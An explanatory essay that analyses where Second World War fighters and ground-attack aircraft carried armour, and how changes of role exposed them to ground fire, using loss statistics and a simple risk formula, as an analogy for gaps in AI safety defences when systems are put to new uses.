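# Armour placed for expected threats: Second World War ground-attack aircraft and the gaps in AI safety defences

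## How armour, the direction of fire and the chance of loss fit together

Most fighter aircraft of the Second World War carried some armour, made of steel plates and thick glass and placed mainly ahead of the pilot and behind the seat. Fighters were meant to fight other aircraft, whose bullets came mostly from the front or the rear. As the war went on, air forces sent many of these fighters to attack troops, trains and airfields. They then met ground fire, or flak, from anti-aircraft guns, machine guns and rifles. Much of it came from below and from the sides, where the aircraft had little or no armour.

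Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also protect their systems against the threats they expect, and they or their customers then put those systems to new uses. The aircraft can therefore be compared with AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. How good the comparison is depends on where the hits on the aircraft came from, how often they were fatal, and what an AI defence protects. Analysing the hits takes a little mathematics.

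### Why designers ration armour

Armour is heavy, and an engine can lift only so much. The Office of War Information's *Design and Operation of United States Combat Aircraft* (1942), a report to the American public, compares the aircraft designer to a man with $75 to spend on a complete outfit, who has to make do with a cheap suit if he buys a $60 overcoat. The designer has a limited amount of horsepower. Some of it is needed to get the aircraft off the ground, and the rest can go towards a faster climb or towards carrying guns, bombs, armour or fuel for longer range. Japan's Zero fighter had almost no protection. It climbed and turned superbly, but one burst of machine-gun fire could destroy it. The American P-40 had armour and leakproof fuel tanks and climbed slowly, although the Office of War Information blamed its engine more than its weight for its poor performance at high altitude.

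Weights given in *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, part of the official US history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, fit this account. The airframe of later P-39 fighters was almost 50 per cent heavier than the prototype's, and the P-40's combat weight grew by almost 20 per cent, mostly because of guns, armour and extra equipment. Stronger engines kept the top speed about level, but the rate of climb tended to fall. The history does not separate the armour from the guns, so the effect of the armour alone cannot be worked out from it.

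Adding protection late could also make an aircraft fly worse. The B-24 bomber entered combat against the German air force with too few guns and too little armour, and the later additions made it heavier and less stable in flight. General James Doolittle, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Britain, preferred the older B-17. The Office of War Information reported that by October 1942 many American fighter pilots wanted less armour and fewer guns.

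Designers did not armour fighters all over because the armour would have weighed too much. Steel plate 10 millimetres thick weighs about 78 kilograms per square metre, so half a square metre behind the pilot's seat weighs about 39 kilograms. A closed box around a seated pilot, say 1.3 metres high, 0.9 long and 0.7 wide, has a surface of about 5.4 square metres and would weigh about 425 kilograms. That is nearly a quarter of the airframe weight of a later P-39 or P-40, which was about 1,800 kilograms, and the engine and fuel tanks would still be unprotected. A plate protects the pilot only from shots that hit it, so a designer who can fit only one or two plates has to decide which directions matter most.

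### Hits, kills and vulnerable area

A hit is any bullet, shell or fragment that strikes the aircraft. A kill is harder to define. *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability* (Bryant, 2021) distinguishes an attrition kill, in which the aircraft is permanently lost, from a mission kill, in which it survives but fails to do its job. Engineers often add a time limit. *Sufficiency of F-22 Testing Plans* (National Academies Press, 1995), a review of plans for testing an American jet fighter, defines an attrition kill as the loss of controlled flight within five minutes of the hit.

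Armour can save a pilot without saving the aircraft, and loss records that list only aircraft do not show this. When Japanese aircraft surprised ten P-40s at Darwin, Australia, in February 1942, the Americans lost eight aircraft but only four pilots. The Office of War Information credited the armour and the fact that the pilots were fighting over friendly territory. One raid is not enough to tell how much each contributed, and a wartime government office had reason to speak well of the P-40.

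Specialists also distinguish an aircraft's susceptibility, the chance that it is hit, from its vulnerability, the chance that it is lost if hit. Armour reduces vulnerability, but it may slightly increase susceptibility because the added weight makes the aircraft less nimble.

Vulnerable area measures an aircraft's weakness to fire from one direction. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Aircraft Survivability's *Proposed MIL-STD-XXX Aircraft Nonnuclear Survivability/Vulnerability Terms* (1976), a draft American military standard, defines it as the presented area, which is the area of the aircraft's silhouette as seen from the gun, multiplied by the probability that a hit is fatal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fighter shows 4 square metres from dead ahead and that one hit in fifty from there is fatal. Its vulnerable area from ahead is 0.08 square metres. From directly below,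 the wings are fully exposed and the fighter shows 20 square metres. If one hit in five from there is fatal, its vulnerable area is 4 square metres, fifty times as much. Part of the difference comes from the lack of armour underneath and part from the larger target.

The direction of fire is the angle at which a shot reaches the aircraft, measured from the aircraft. Ground fire therefore does not always count as fire from below. When a pilot dives straight at a gun on the ground, the gun's fire comes from ahead, where the armour is. As the aircraft flies past, the same gun hits it from below or from the side.

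The draft standard ties each figure for vulnerable area to a type of weapon and a level of kill, as well as to a direction. In one of its examples, an aircraft has two separate fuel lines, either of which can feed the engine. The second line serves as a spare if plain bullets hit the first, but it does not protect the aircraft against incendiary bullets, because a hit on either line can start a fire that destroys the aircraft.

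### The risk formula

These pieces combine into one formula:

risk per hit = sum over all directions of (share of hits from that direction × chance that such a hit is fatal)

The shares of fire coming from each direction add up to 100 per cent, and they depend on the enemy and the mission. Armour lowers the chance of a fatal hit from the directions it covers.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of wartime memoranda by the statistician Abraham Wald, uses an equation of the same form, but adds up chances of survival over the parts of an aircraft instead of chances of loss over directions. Wald also proved that damage on returning aircraft is not enough to work out both the spread of hits and the chance of surviving a hit on each part. Analysts have to find the spread separately, from the known scatter of the guns or by test firing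 with dummy bullets. A designer who places armour before the fighting starts has to forecast the spread.

The F-22's engineers treated the direction of fire more simply. They averaged the aircraft's vulnerable area over six views (top, bottom, front, back, left and right), and the averages became limits in the contract. Because this method gives every view equal weight, it is a poor guide for an aircraft that takes most of its hits from below. The engineers also took the expected mission into account. The F-22's stated job was to fight other aircraft over hostile territory, so they assumed that it would have burned 40 per cent of its fuel on the way in and emptied certain critical tanks. That assumption alone cut the vulnerable areas by 30 per cent.

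How much can armour at the front and rear cover? Picture the aircraft at the centre of a large sphere, where each point on the sphere is a direction from which a shot could come. A cone with its tip at the aircraft marks out a round cap on the sphere. Let θ be the cone's half-angle, the angle between its centre line and its side. On a sphere of radius r, the cap has an area of 2πr²(1 − cos θ), and the whole sphere has an area of 4πr². The cone therefore covers this fraction of all directions:

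(1 − cos θ) / 2

At 20° this comes to 0.03, so a pair of cones, one ahead and one behind, covers about 6 per cent of all directions. Wider cones need much more armour. A pair at 45° covers 29 per cent, and a pair at 60° covers half.

Six per cent sounds like very little, but it is a share of directions, and bullets do not arrive evenly from all of them. Take a fighter whose armour works inside the two 20° cones. All the numbers here are invented. A hit from inside the cones is fatal 2 per cent of the time, and a hit from anywhere else 20 per cent of the time. In air combat, 80 per cent of hits come from inside the cones, and the risk per hit is

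0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.056, or 5.6 per cent.

The squadron then switches to ground targets, and only 15 per cent of hits come from inside the cones:

0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.173, or 17.3 per cent.

The risk per hit has tripled, although the aircraft has not changed. Suppose that without armour 20 per cent of hits from any direction would be fatal. The armour then reduces the risk by 14.4 percentage points in air combat but by only 2.7 points in ground attack. The aircraft carries the same weight of steel for less than a fifth of the benefit.

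The tripling depends on the tenfold gap between 2 and 20 per cent. If hits from outside the cones were fatal only 4 per cent of the time, the switch would raise the risk per hit from 2.4 to 3.7 per cent, which a squadron might hardly notice. A lack of armour underneath therefore explains a large rise in risk only if hits from underneath are much deadlier than the others.

Air forces often count losses per sortie (one flight by one aircraft), which depend on the number of hits as well as the risk per hit. Suppose the invented fighter takes one hit in every ten sorties. In air combat, the squadron loses about 6 aircraft per thousand sorties. If it takes just as many hits in ground attack, it loses about 17. If flying low over guns also triples the number of hits, it loses about 50. The direction of the hits and their number each account for a factor of three in this ninefold rise, so someone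 who compared only the first and last figures might wrongly blame all of it on armour in the wrong place.

### The same ideas for AI systems

Bryant has already applied the aircraft terms "susceptibility" and "vulnerability" to cyberattacks on aircraft in flight, but AI safety has its own terms.

A threat model is an explicit description of who or what a defence should stop and how the harm would come. For a fighter, it might be enemy aircraft firing machine guns and cannon from ahead or behind. For a chat model, an AI system that answers written messages, it might be a user who types a request for help building a weapon. A threat model is partly a forecast, so it can be wrong. The Office of War Information wrote that American officers of the 1930s could not predict with any accuracy where their aircraft would fight, so they asked for aircraft that could defend American shores.

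A system's attack surface is every route by which harm can reach it, including routes nobody has listed. For the fighter, this includes every kind of projectile from every direction. For the chat model, it includes typed requests, uploaded files, any web pages the model reads, and faults in its training that can cause harm without an attacker.

A safeguard is any measure that makes an AI failure less likely or less harmful. Examples include refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, and an input filter, a separate program that screens messages before the model receives them.

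Coverage is the share of the attack surface that a defence protects or a test examines. For directions around an aircraft, it can be given as a percentage, such as the 6 per cent above. Weapons, speeds and the state of the aircraft also vary, and National Academies Press' *Vulnerability Assessment Tools* calls the combinations "virtually infinite". Engineers test a few and use models to estimate the rest. AI developers have no equivalent of the sphere of directions, because nobody has a complete list of attack routes. They can say that a test examined one route and skipped another, but seldom what percentage of all routes it examined.

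When a system changes role, it faces different threats from those its defences address. A chat model changes role when its developer gives it a web browser and lets it act on what it finds. A change of role can turn out well. The P-39 was outclassed at high altitude over western Europe but did well at low altitude on the Russian front, where its work was closer to what its designers had in mind.

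The same risk formula applies to AI safety defences, with routes in place of directions. The risk from each route is the share of harmful attempts that use it, multiplied by the chance that such an attempt succeeds. But a human attacker can search for the unprotected route and send every attempt that way.

AI developers may have built defences that work against the threats they listed, then used the systems where harm comes by other routes. Finding out whether this is true of a given system requires knowing which routes harm takes and how often it gets through on each. Aircraft losses to ground fire should be examined in the same way, because missing armour may explain only some of them.

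## American fighters sent against ground targets: the P-47 and the P-51

The P-47 Thunderbolt and the P-51 Mustang were single-seat American fighters that spent much of the last year of the European war attacking ground targets. They had similar armour but very different engines, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much the missing armour mattered. If gaps in the armour caused most of the losses to ground fire, the two types should have gone down about equally often when hit. The surviving figures are poor, but they suggest that the rates differed.

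### Where the armour sat

The P-47's steel plates protected the pilot from the front and from behind, according to *P-47 Armor Plate*, a National Museum of the USAF description of plates in the Air Force's collection. A windscreen of thick armoured glass protected the pilot's head from the front, and the engine gave some extra shelter. The P-51 had a similar layout, also designed for air combat. Such plates could stop most machine-gun bullets, but a cannon shell fired at short range might go through.

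Both aircraft had mostly thin aluminium below and beside the pilot. The P-47's belly held long air ducts running to and from a turbocharger, a compressor in the rear fuselage that gave the engine enough air at high altitude. The P-51's radiator was under the fuselage, behind the cockpit. Pipes connected it to the engine in the nose, and a hole anywhere in that loop could drain the coolant.

The ducts reflect the P-47's original purpose. Air & Space Magazine's *The Day After D-Day* recounts that the designers conceived the plane as a high-altitude interceptor, and that few people expected the ground-attack role it took on in 1943, eight months after its first combat.

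### From escort to ground attack

At first the P-47 mainly escorted American bombers from England. According to *D-Day 1944*, by the Air Force historian Hallion (1994), the P-51B entered service in December 1943 and could accompany the bombers to Berlin and back. It was also more agile than the P-47 and used less fuel. The Ninth Air Force, which supported the American armies in France, needed a sturdy attack fighter, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Cold Front* describes the P-47 as a perfect fit. In the Eighth Air Force, which flew the heavy bombers and their escorts, only the 56th Fighter Group kept its P-47s, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *P-47s Did It All*. The Eighth's P-51s continued to escort bombers but also attacked airfields and trains.

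The *Statistical Digest* (US Army Air Forces, 1945) shows how quickly the fighters' work changed. Its combat tables, from *Bombs Dropped Overseas, by Theater* onwards, record that fighters in the European theatre dropped 24 tons of bombs in 1943, 52,171 tons in 1944 and 40,661 tons in the first five months of 1945. Most of the change came in the spring of 1944. Fighters dropped 131 tons that March and 10,322 tons in June, the month of the Normandy landings. Their use of heavy machine-gun ammunition rose from about 1.3 million rounds in 1943 to nearly 60 million in 1944, but that total includes shots at both aircraft and ground targets.

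### What a strafing run does to the direction of fire

Strafing means firing an aircraft's guns at a target on the ground, usually from very low down. Flying this low affects the direction from which ground fire reaches the aircraft. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that a fighter crosses an airfield at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 180 metres per second, about 400 miles an hour. An anti-aircraft gun with a range of 1,000 metres stands 200 metres to one side of the fighter's path.

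The fighter is in range for about 11 seconds. For about the first two and a half seconds, the gun lies within 20° of the fighter's nose, inside the front cone from the earlier armour-coverage example. For the last two and a half seconds, it lies within 20° of the tail. During the six seconds in between, the gun is outside both cones and less than 600 metres away. At the closest point it is only about 9° below the horizontal, so its fire arrives almost straight from the side. The fighter's own speed shifts all these angles somewhat towards the nose. Fire from underneath matters more when a pilot pulls out of a dive and turns the aircraft's belly towards guns still ahead.

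So the fighter spends more than half of the run exposed where it has no armour. It may take a smaller share of its hits there, because at the closest point it crosses the gunner's view at about 50° a second, which is very hard to follow with a gun, while a gunner straight ahead hardly has to move the barrel. The American loss figures give the cause of each loss but not the direction of the hits, so they do not show how large that share was.

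### Losses by cause

The Army Air Forces recorded 5,324 fighters lost on combat missions in the European theatre, and attributed 2,449 of the losses to anti-aircraft fire, 1,691 to enemy aircraft and 1,184 to other causes. The digest's totals combine all fighter types, so they cannot show whether the P-47 or the P-51 suffered more. The last column below gives the share of heavy bomber losses caused by anti-aircraft fire in the same theatre.

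| Period | Fighters lost | To enemy aircraft | To flak | To other causes | Flak share, fighters | Flak share, heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 178 | 161 | 1 | 16 | under 1% | 22% |
| 1944 | 3,765 | 1,293 | 1,611 | 861 | 43% | 45% |
| January–May 1945 | 1,371 | 227 | 837 | 307 | 61% | 64% |

(Ten more fighters fell to enemy aircraft in 1942.)

In May 1944 German aircraft still shot down more American fighters than flak did, 176 against 98. In June flak shot down 226 and German aircraft 147, and flak continued to shoot down more every month until the end of the war. We would expect this if fighters built to face other aircraft had met a different threat.

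But the bombers' column complicates that reading. The heavy bombers kept the same role throughout, flying high over defended targets, yet flak's share of their losses rose from 22 to 64 per cent. Part of the reason is that the German fighter force was collapsing. Hallion counts 2,262 German fighter pilots killed in the months of 1944 before the Normandy landings, out of a force that averaged 2,283 at any one time. With fewer German fighters in the air, flak would have caused a growing share of American losses even if P-47s had never attacked ground targets.

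The numbers of aircraft lost are more informative than the shares. Between 1943 and 1944, heavy bomber losses to flak rose sevenfold, from 228 to 1,587, while fighter losses to flak rose from 1 to 1,611. The fighter force grew greatly, but hardly enough to explain that increase.

Losses in the Mediterranean theatre provide another check, because fighters there took up bombing earlier. In 1943 they dropped 10,459 tons of bombs and lost 115 aircraft to flak, while fighters in the European theatre dropped 24 tons and lost 1. Flak caused about 11 per cent of the Mediterranean fighters' losses that year. The comparison is loose because the defences, bases and aircraft differed between the theatres, but it still supports the view that the new role led to the flak losses.

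Flak probably also caused some of the losses listed under "other causes". In March 1944 that heading covered 91 of the 191 fighters lost, and nobody could have known what happened to every aircraft that failed to return.

*8th Air force fighters lost to Flak* (2020), a blog post that summarises an American report of August 1945, lists 192 fighters lost by the Eighth Air Force's 65th Fighter Wing, 120 of them P-51s. Seventy-five went down while strafing airfields, 21 while strafing whatever targets their pilots came across, and 19 while attacking anti-aircraft guns. These low-level attacks account for 60 per cent of the wing's losses.

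None of this shows that armour would have saved the aircraft, because flying low also exposes a fighter to more hits. To find the effect of protection, analysts have to look at what happened after a hit.

### Air-cooled and liquid-cooled engines

Hallion rates the P-47 as more survivable than the British Typhoon, the other main Allied fighter-bomber in Normandy, partly because of the P-47's engine. The Typhoon had a radiator under its nose that was vulnerable to ground fire. The P-47 had a radial engine, whose cylinders are arranged in a ring and cooled by the air flowing past them, so it had no radiator to puncture. Some P-47s came home with whole cylinders shot off.

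The P-51's engine depended on liquid coolant. One small hole in the cooling system could let the coolant out, and the engine would overheat and stop, often within minutes. Hallion judges the P-51 and the Spitfire disappointing in ground attack for this reason, and says the Allies used them far more for fighting other aircraft.

Figures from a 1950 study of wartime aircraft vulnerability by RAND, an American research organisation, seem to support this. They give the percentage of aircraft hit by anti-aircraft fire that were lost. *Best USAAF fighter for escort missions over Japan*, a discussion on an aviation forum, quotes them from a book by William Wolf, who took them from RAND.

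| Fighter | Engine cooling | Share lost after being hit |
|---|---|---|
| P-47 Thunderbolt | Air | 10% |
| F4F/FM-2 Wildcat | Air | 22% |
| F6F Hellcat | Air | 25% |
| P-38 Lightning (two engines) | Liquid | 25% |
| F4U Corsair | Air | 26% |
| P-51 Mustang | Liquid | 29% |

The large difference between the P-47's and P-51's loss rates after a hit is hard to attribute to armour, since both types had plates ahead of and behind the pilot and little elsewhere. If the P-47's 10 per cent is roughly what the P-51's rate would have been without a vulnerable cooling system, then that system caused nearly two thirds of the P-51's losses after a hit, and armour under the pilot's seat would have prevented few of them.

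The rest of the table makes that calculation doubtful. The Wildcat, Hellcat and Corsair were all air-cooled, and all three did much worse than the P-47. The Hellcat and Corsair used the same basic engine as the P-47, the Pratt & Whitney R-2800. Air cooling therefore cannot fully explain the P-47's figure of 10 per cent. The P-47 was big and strongly built, which may have helped. The other three were naval fighters that mostly fought over the Pacific, where a damaged aircraft often had to cross open sea to reach a carrier or an island.

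The forum post also omits the sample sizes. If RAND had counted only 20 hit aircraft of each type, loss rates of 10 and 29 per cent would mean about 2 losses against 6, a gap that luck could easily produce. With 100 of each type, luck would almost never produce so wide a gap. An analyst would want about 1,800 hit aircraft of each type before treating the smaller difference between the P-51's 29 per cent and the Corsair's 26 per cent as real.

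The percentages give the risk per aircraft hit, which differs from the risk per hit because one aircraft may have taken a single bullet and another a dozen. They also depend on knowing which missing aircraft had been hit, and missing aircraft cannot be inspected.

Another set of figures also favours the P-47, but the evidence is even weaker than RAND's. When RedKestrel and HR_Zunzun (2018) debated the P-47's toughness in a discussion of a flight-simulator game, HR_Zunzun cited unnamed official reports on the Eighth Air Force in which 19 per cent of P-47s were lost after a hit, against 46 per cent of P-51s. Both percentages are well above RAND's, perhaps because the Eighth's fighters flew a long way from home. Others in the discussion objected that the Corsair and the P-51 had similar loss rates in the Korean War. That fits RAND's figures for those two types and is another reason not to attribute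 everything to the cooling system.

The engine and armour explanations also overlap. The P-51's radiator was vital, had little protection, and was on the side of the aircraft that now faced the guns. Plate around the radiator and its pipes might have protected them, but it would have added weight. So the P-51 does show a weakness that mattered more after a change of role, but the weakness was in the cooling system at least as much as in the armour around the pilot.

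### The strafing figures that favour the P-51

The P-51 ranks first by a different measure, the number of German aircraft destroyed on the ground for each fighter lost while strafing. A contributor on another page of *Best USAAF fighter for escort missions over Japan* gives the figures for the Eighth's fighters. The P-51s destroyed 3,200 aircraft and lost 569, a ratio of 5.6. The P-47s destroyed 740 and lost 200, a ratio of 3.7, and the P-38s destroyed 161 and lost 109, a ratio of 1.5.

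This does not directly contradict RAND, because the ratio depends on how many targets the pilots found as well as on how well their aircraft withstood damage. A squadron that catches 60 parked aircraft on one airfield can destroy three times as many as a squadron that catches 20, while losing the same number of its own. Being hit less often also improves the ratio. The P-51 was more agile than the P-47 at low level, and some contributors to the thread think it took fewer hits for that reason.

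Dates matter even more. Fighters in the European theatre destroyed 6,796 aircraft on the ground, 3,703 of them in April 1945 alone, when Germany was close to defeat. That month they destroyed about 18 aircraft on the ground for every fighter that flak shot down on any kind of mission, compared with 1.5 in August 1944. This twelvefold change is far bigger than the gap between the P-47 and the P-51. By April 1945 almost all of the Eighth's fighter groups flew P-51s, so the P-51 scored most of the Eighth's easy victories at the end. The P-38s had done their strafing earlier, when pilots were still learning how to attack airfields and the Germans had more fighters to defend them.

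Distance puts the P-51 at a disadvantage in both comparisons. Suppose a P-51 with a punctured radiator can fly for another ten minutes at 250 miles an hour, or about 40 miles. That would get a pilot from the Normandy battlefield to a friendly airstrip, since some strips lay only a few thousand yards from the German lines, but it would not save a pilot who had been strafing an airfield near Berlin. Even if the two aircraft had been equally tough, a P-47 supporting troops at the front could have come home with damage that would have brought down a P-51 deep inside Germany.

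RAND's study noted that the distance back to base affected the percentages. HR_Zunzun thinks distance explains little of the gap within the Eighth, because the average P-51 sortie was only 16 per cent longer than the average P-47 sortie, at 4.3 hours against 3.7. But average sortie length doesn't show how far from base the aircraft were hit. An escort flight with no strafing and a flight that attacked a ground target at its farthest point could last equally long and carry very different risks.

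The Eighth's own records do not agree well either. The three strafing totals add up to 878 fighters lost, while the report of August 1945 attributes only 522 of the Eighth's losses to enemy flak. Some of the difference may come from pilots who flew into the ground or trees while strafing, and some from losses that nobody saw. *8th AF FC kills/losses summary*, an amateur compilation of the Eighth's victory credits, mission totals and missing-crew reports, warns of errors because its sources conflict. Its work on the losses of unknown cause was also unfinished.

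The two comparisons therefore measure different things under different conditions. RAND's percentages come closer to measuring protection, because they cover only aircraft that had already been hit. They make it likely that the P-47 survived damage better than the P-51, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### What pilots and commanders changed

Pilots could do little about the armour, so they changed how they attacked. Many made only one pass, fast and very low. The first pass had the benefit of surprise. A second would have doubled the time in range, from 11 seconds to 22 in the earlier example, and every gunner on the airfield would have been ready.

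The P-47 was heavy, and in a dive it kept sinking for a while after the pilot pulled back on the stick. *Best USAAF fighter for escort missions over Japan* says that pilots therefore dived at shallow angles and did not start a dive below a minimum height. It also describes attacks in which some fighters went in low while others stayed above to watch for German aircraft. This let the low pilots concentrate on the ground, but it did not protect them from flak.

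According to *P47 Thunderbolt*, an account of how the aircraft fought, pilots usually dropped their two 500-pound bombs first because losing the weight made the aircraft more manoeuvrable. They then attacked with rockets and machine guns.

Some pilots attacked the anti-aircraft guns directly to protect the rest of the formation. This was dangerous, and the 65th Fighter Wing lost 19 fighters in such attacks. When the target was near the front line, the army could attack some of the guns instead. In the procedure Hallion describes for air support in Normandy, the artillery marked the target with coloured smoke and, if possible, shelled known German anti-aircraft positions as the fighters came in.

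Commanders could also choose which aircraft to send. The Ninth Air Force's IX Tactical Air Command had 24 squadrons of P-47s for the fighting in Normandy, and the P-47 flew most of the close support for American troops. The fighter that seems to have survived damage best therefore flew where the ground fire was heaviest, with no new armour.

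## Aircraft armoured for ground fire: the Typhoon, the Fw 190 F and the Il-2

Some designers did put armour underneath. In Britain, Hawker added plates to the Typhoon once it had become a ground-attack aircraft. In Germany, Focke-Wulf built an attack version of its Fw 190 fighter with armour along the belly. In the Soviet Union, Sergei Ilyushin designed the Il-2 from the start to fly low over enemy troops, and made the armour part of its structure. Ground fire still brought down all three, so it is useful to ask what the armour stopped, what drawbacks it had, and where the aircraft remained weak.

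### The Typhoon: plates around a radiator

In 1938 the British Air Ministry asked for a fighter that could reach at least 400 miles an hour at 15,000 feet. The Typhoon's thick wing made it disappointing above 20,000 feet, so the RAF used it at lower altitudes, first against the German fighter-bombers that raided the English coast and then against ground targets. According to the RAF Museum's *Hawker Typhoon 1B*, it excelled at ground attack.

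The Typhoon's engine was liquid-cooled, like the P-51's, and the radiator hung under the nose. To protect the aircraft from ground fire, Hawker added about 780 pounds (350 kilograms) of armour. The plates lined the sides and bottom of the cockpit and engine compartment, and the radiator housing. Hawker made this change as the Typhoon was becoming a fighter-bomber. The first bomb racks came in October 1942, and by mid-1943 every new Typhoon could carry bombs.

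Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Typhoon* gives a loaded weight of 13,250 pounds, so the added armour was about 6 per cent of that. Spread over so much of the aircraft, the armour can't have been very thick. If the plates covered 10 square metres, which is a guess, they averaged about 4.5 millimetres. On the Il-2, 6 millimetres of steel stopped rifle-calibre bullets and nothing bigger. A radiator also needs air flowing through it, so designers couldn't close off its front with plate, and a gun straight ahead of a diving Typhoon could still hit it.

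The armour's effect on performance is hard to isolate because Hawker was also adding other loads to the aircraft. Price, in *The rocket-firing Typhoons in Normandy*, gives the weight of each rocket as 91 pounds, and eight of them with their steel rails weighed about 1,200 pounds. They reduced the top speed by 38 miles an hour, probably more through drag than weight, and armour plates inside the skin add no drag. But the heavier aircraft needed bigger brakes, and later a four-bladed propeller to take off with two 1,000-pound bombs.

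### Typhoon losses in Normandy

The best loss figures count pilots and cover only Canadian squadrons. According to the Government of Canada's *The Normandy Campaign*, part of an official history, three Typhoon squadrons lost 25 pilots in the campaign and nine Spitfire squadrons lost 58. That is about eight pilots per Typhoon squadron and six per Spitfire squadron. The history gives causes only for the Spitfire losses: 21 pilots were lost to flak, 17 to enemy aircraft, 12 to mechanical failure and similar problems, and 8 to unknown causes.

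Each squadron lost about three pilots to flak if it caused the same share of the Typhoon losses, and about eight if it caused all of them. The number was probably in the upper part of that range, since Typhoons seldom met German aircraft. One of the three squadrons scored its first air victory only in late September. Some of the 25 losses must have had other causes, though. Dust from the Normandy airstrips wore out Typhoon engines quickly, and over the aircraft's whole career 23 pilots died because the tail broke off.

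The air force's tour limits are another sign of the danger. Canadian Spitfire pilots finished a tour after 200 flying hours, and Typhoon pilots after 100 sorties. A Typhoon sortie often lasted about an hour, so a Typhoon tour was roughly half as long in flying hours. The Government of Canada attributes the difference to more low flying in a more temperamental aircraft.

Losses varied a good deal with the defences. On 7 August 1944 Typhoons flew 294 sorties against German armoured columns near Mortain and lost three aircraft, or one per 98 sorties. Price notes that the columns had relatively poor anti-aircraft cover. On 18 August one Canadian squadron lost two Typhoons in 57 strafing sorties around Falaise, or about one per 28. Luck could account for the difference, because even at the Mortain rate a squadron would lose two or more aircraft in 57 sorties about one time in nine. The aircraft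 had the same armour on both days, so loss rates like these are a poor measure of how well it worked.

Pilots also protected themselves by keeping their distance. Against a well-defended target, they dived at 60° from about 8,000 feet, fired all eight rockets together as they passed 4,000 feet, and climbed away out of range of the light guns. Against a weakly defended one, they came in at 25° and fired from 1,500 feet. The steep attack meant firing from about 1,700 yards instead of 1,000, so pilots missed more often with a rocket that was already inaccurate. In combat, a full salvo had less than a one per cent chance of hitting a tank.

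Hallion thinks that fighter-bombers over Normandy suffered considerably fewer losses than ordinary attack aircraft or dive bombers would have. He gives no figures for the comparison, but if he is right, a fighter's speed and agility protected it as much as a lot of armour would have.

### The Fw 190 F: a fighter with an armoured belly

The Fw 190 started with an advantage over the Typhoon because its BMW engine was air-cooled and an armoured ring at the front of the nose already protected the oil cooler. Focke-Wulf began testing an attack version in May 1942, using an early fighter with bomb racks under the fuselage and wings.

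The production aircraft, the Fw 190 F, had new plates under the fuselage to shield the pilot and the fuel tanks. Focke-Wulf also added armour to the engine cowling and around the landing-gear mechanism. An aircraft hit in the landing gear could keep flying but might be wrecked on landing. German factories built more than 4,000 of the F series, including at least 3,400 F-8s.

The weight of the plates is less certain than their position. A reasonable rough guess is 195 kilograms, the weight of five square metres of 5-millimetre steel. That is nearly 5 per cent of the loaded weight of a late-war Fw 190 fighter, which was about 4,270 kilograms. The extra weight would make the aircraft climb more slowly and raise its stalling speed by about 2 per cent, which matters to a pilot turning hard near the ground.

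In 1940 a bigger engine and a stronger airframe added about 635 kilograms to an Fw 190 prototype, and its handling deteriorated. Focke-Wulf responded by enlarging the wing by more than a fifth. The attack version had to lift its armour and bombs with this larger wing.

The designers saved weight elsewhere by removing guns. One early bomb-carrying model lost its two outer cannon, and the F-8 had only the two cannon in the wing roots and two machine guns. This left the aircraft less able to fight back if enemy fighters caught it. The F-8 also had a modified fuel injector that gave it extra power at low altitude for a few minutes at a time.

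The production numbers suggest that the German air force wanted the Fw 190 F, but they don't measure how well its armour protected it. To know how many aircraft the plates saved, an analyst would need to compare the share of hit Fw 190 Fs that were lost with the share for unplated Fw 190s attacking similar targets.

### The Il-2: armour as structure

The idea of an armoured attack aircraft predates all three. Plavins (2002), in *Soviet Assault Aviation 1938-1945*, traces it to a German Junkers aircraft of 1917, which ground fire could hardly damage. Britain designed one the following year. The Soviet air force issued requirements for armoured attack aircraft in March 1928, but ten years later it still had no satisfactory one.

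Plavins lists the obstacles: engines were too weak, suitable armour was too heavy, engines overheated inside the armour, and pilots couldn't see out properly. In one design, the pilot could look only one degree below the horizontal. From 15 metres up, that hides all the ground closer than about 860 metres, which is most of what a low-flying pilot wants to attack.

Some Soviet officers proposed a faster aircraft with thinner armour because they believed speed would make flak ineffective. Hallion's judgement supports much the same case for the fighter-bombers of 1944. But the aircraft the Soviet air force adopted in this class reached only about 249 kilometres an hour near the ground, and it also fell short of the requirements.

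Ilyushin's 1938 design made the armour part of the aircraft's structure. In most aircraft, a metal frame and skin carry the loads of flight, and armour plates only add weight. In the Il-2, armour replaced the frame and skin of the whole front and middle of the fuselage. The same steel carried the loads and stopped bullets, which saved the weight of a separate structure there. The first prototype flew in October 1939. War with Finland began the next month, and the loss of many Soviet bombers to anti-aircraft guns strengthened the case for such an aircraft.

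The shell of the first prototype enclosed the crew, the engine, the radiators and the fuel. It weighed 700 kilograms, about 15 per cent of the loaded aircraft, which is enough for some 15 square metres of steel 6 millimetres thick. In service the steel ranged from 5 to 12 millimetres, with the thickest plates around the pilot, who also sat behind glass up to 65 millimetres thick.

The armour stopped rifle and machine-gun bullets, along with glancing hits from larger shells. Il-2 pilots interviewed after the war named 20- and 37-millimetre guns as their main danger, so accounts that say the armour deflected cannon shells in general go too far. Still, an Il-2 often survived one or two hits from 20-millimetre shells, and a gunner rarely had time to score more as it flew past. An Il-2 that attacked the gun itself was a much easier target. The wings, tail and rear fuselage had no such protection,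 and on many Il-2s the rear fuselage was made of wood.

Defenders looked for ways round the armour, as attackers later did with patched AI systems. In 1944 the Finns, who were short of light guns, brought up 76-millimetre guns from their home defences and tried several kinds of shell. These guns could easily have destroyed an Il-2, but their crews couldn't react fast enough to an aircraft flying so low. Flying low therefore protected the Il-2 from the larger guns, and its armour protected it from many of the smaller ones.

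### Losses despite the armour

The Soviet Union still lost huge numbers of Il-2s. Flight Journal estimates that about 70 per cent of the 36,163 built were lost, only half of them in combat, which implies more than 12,000 combat losses. Another count, which includes the Il-2's successor, gives 10,762 for the whole war. Either way, many aircraft were lost to accidents and wear, which armour could not prevent.

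Lack of training made the first weeks especially bad. One regiment went into action in June 1941 with pilots who had learned to take off and land but had never fired the aircraft's guns. Its full strength was 65 Il-2s, and by 10 July it had 10 left.

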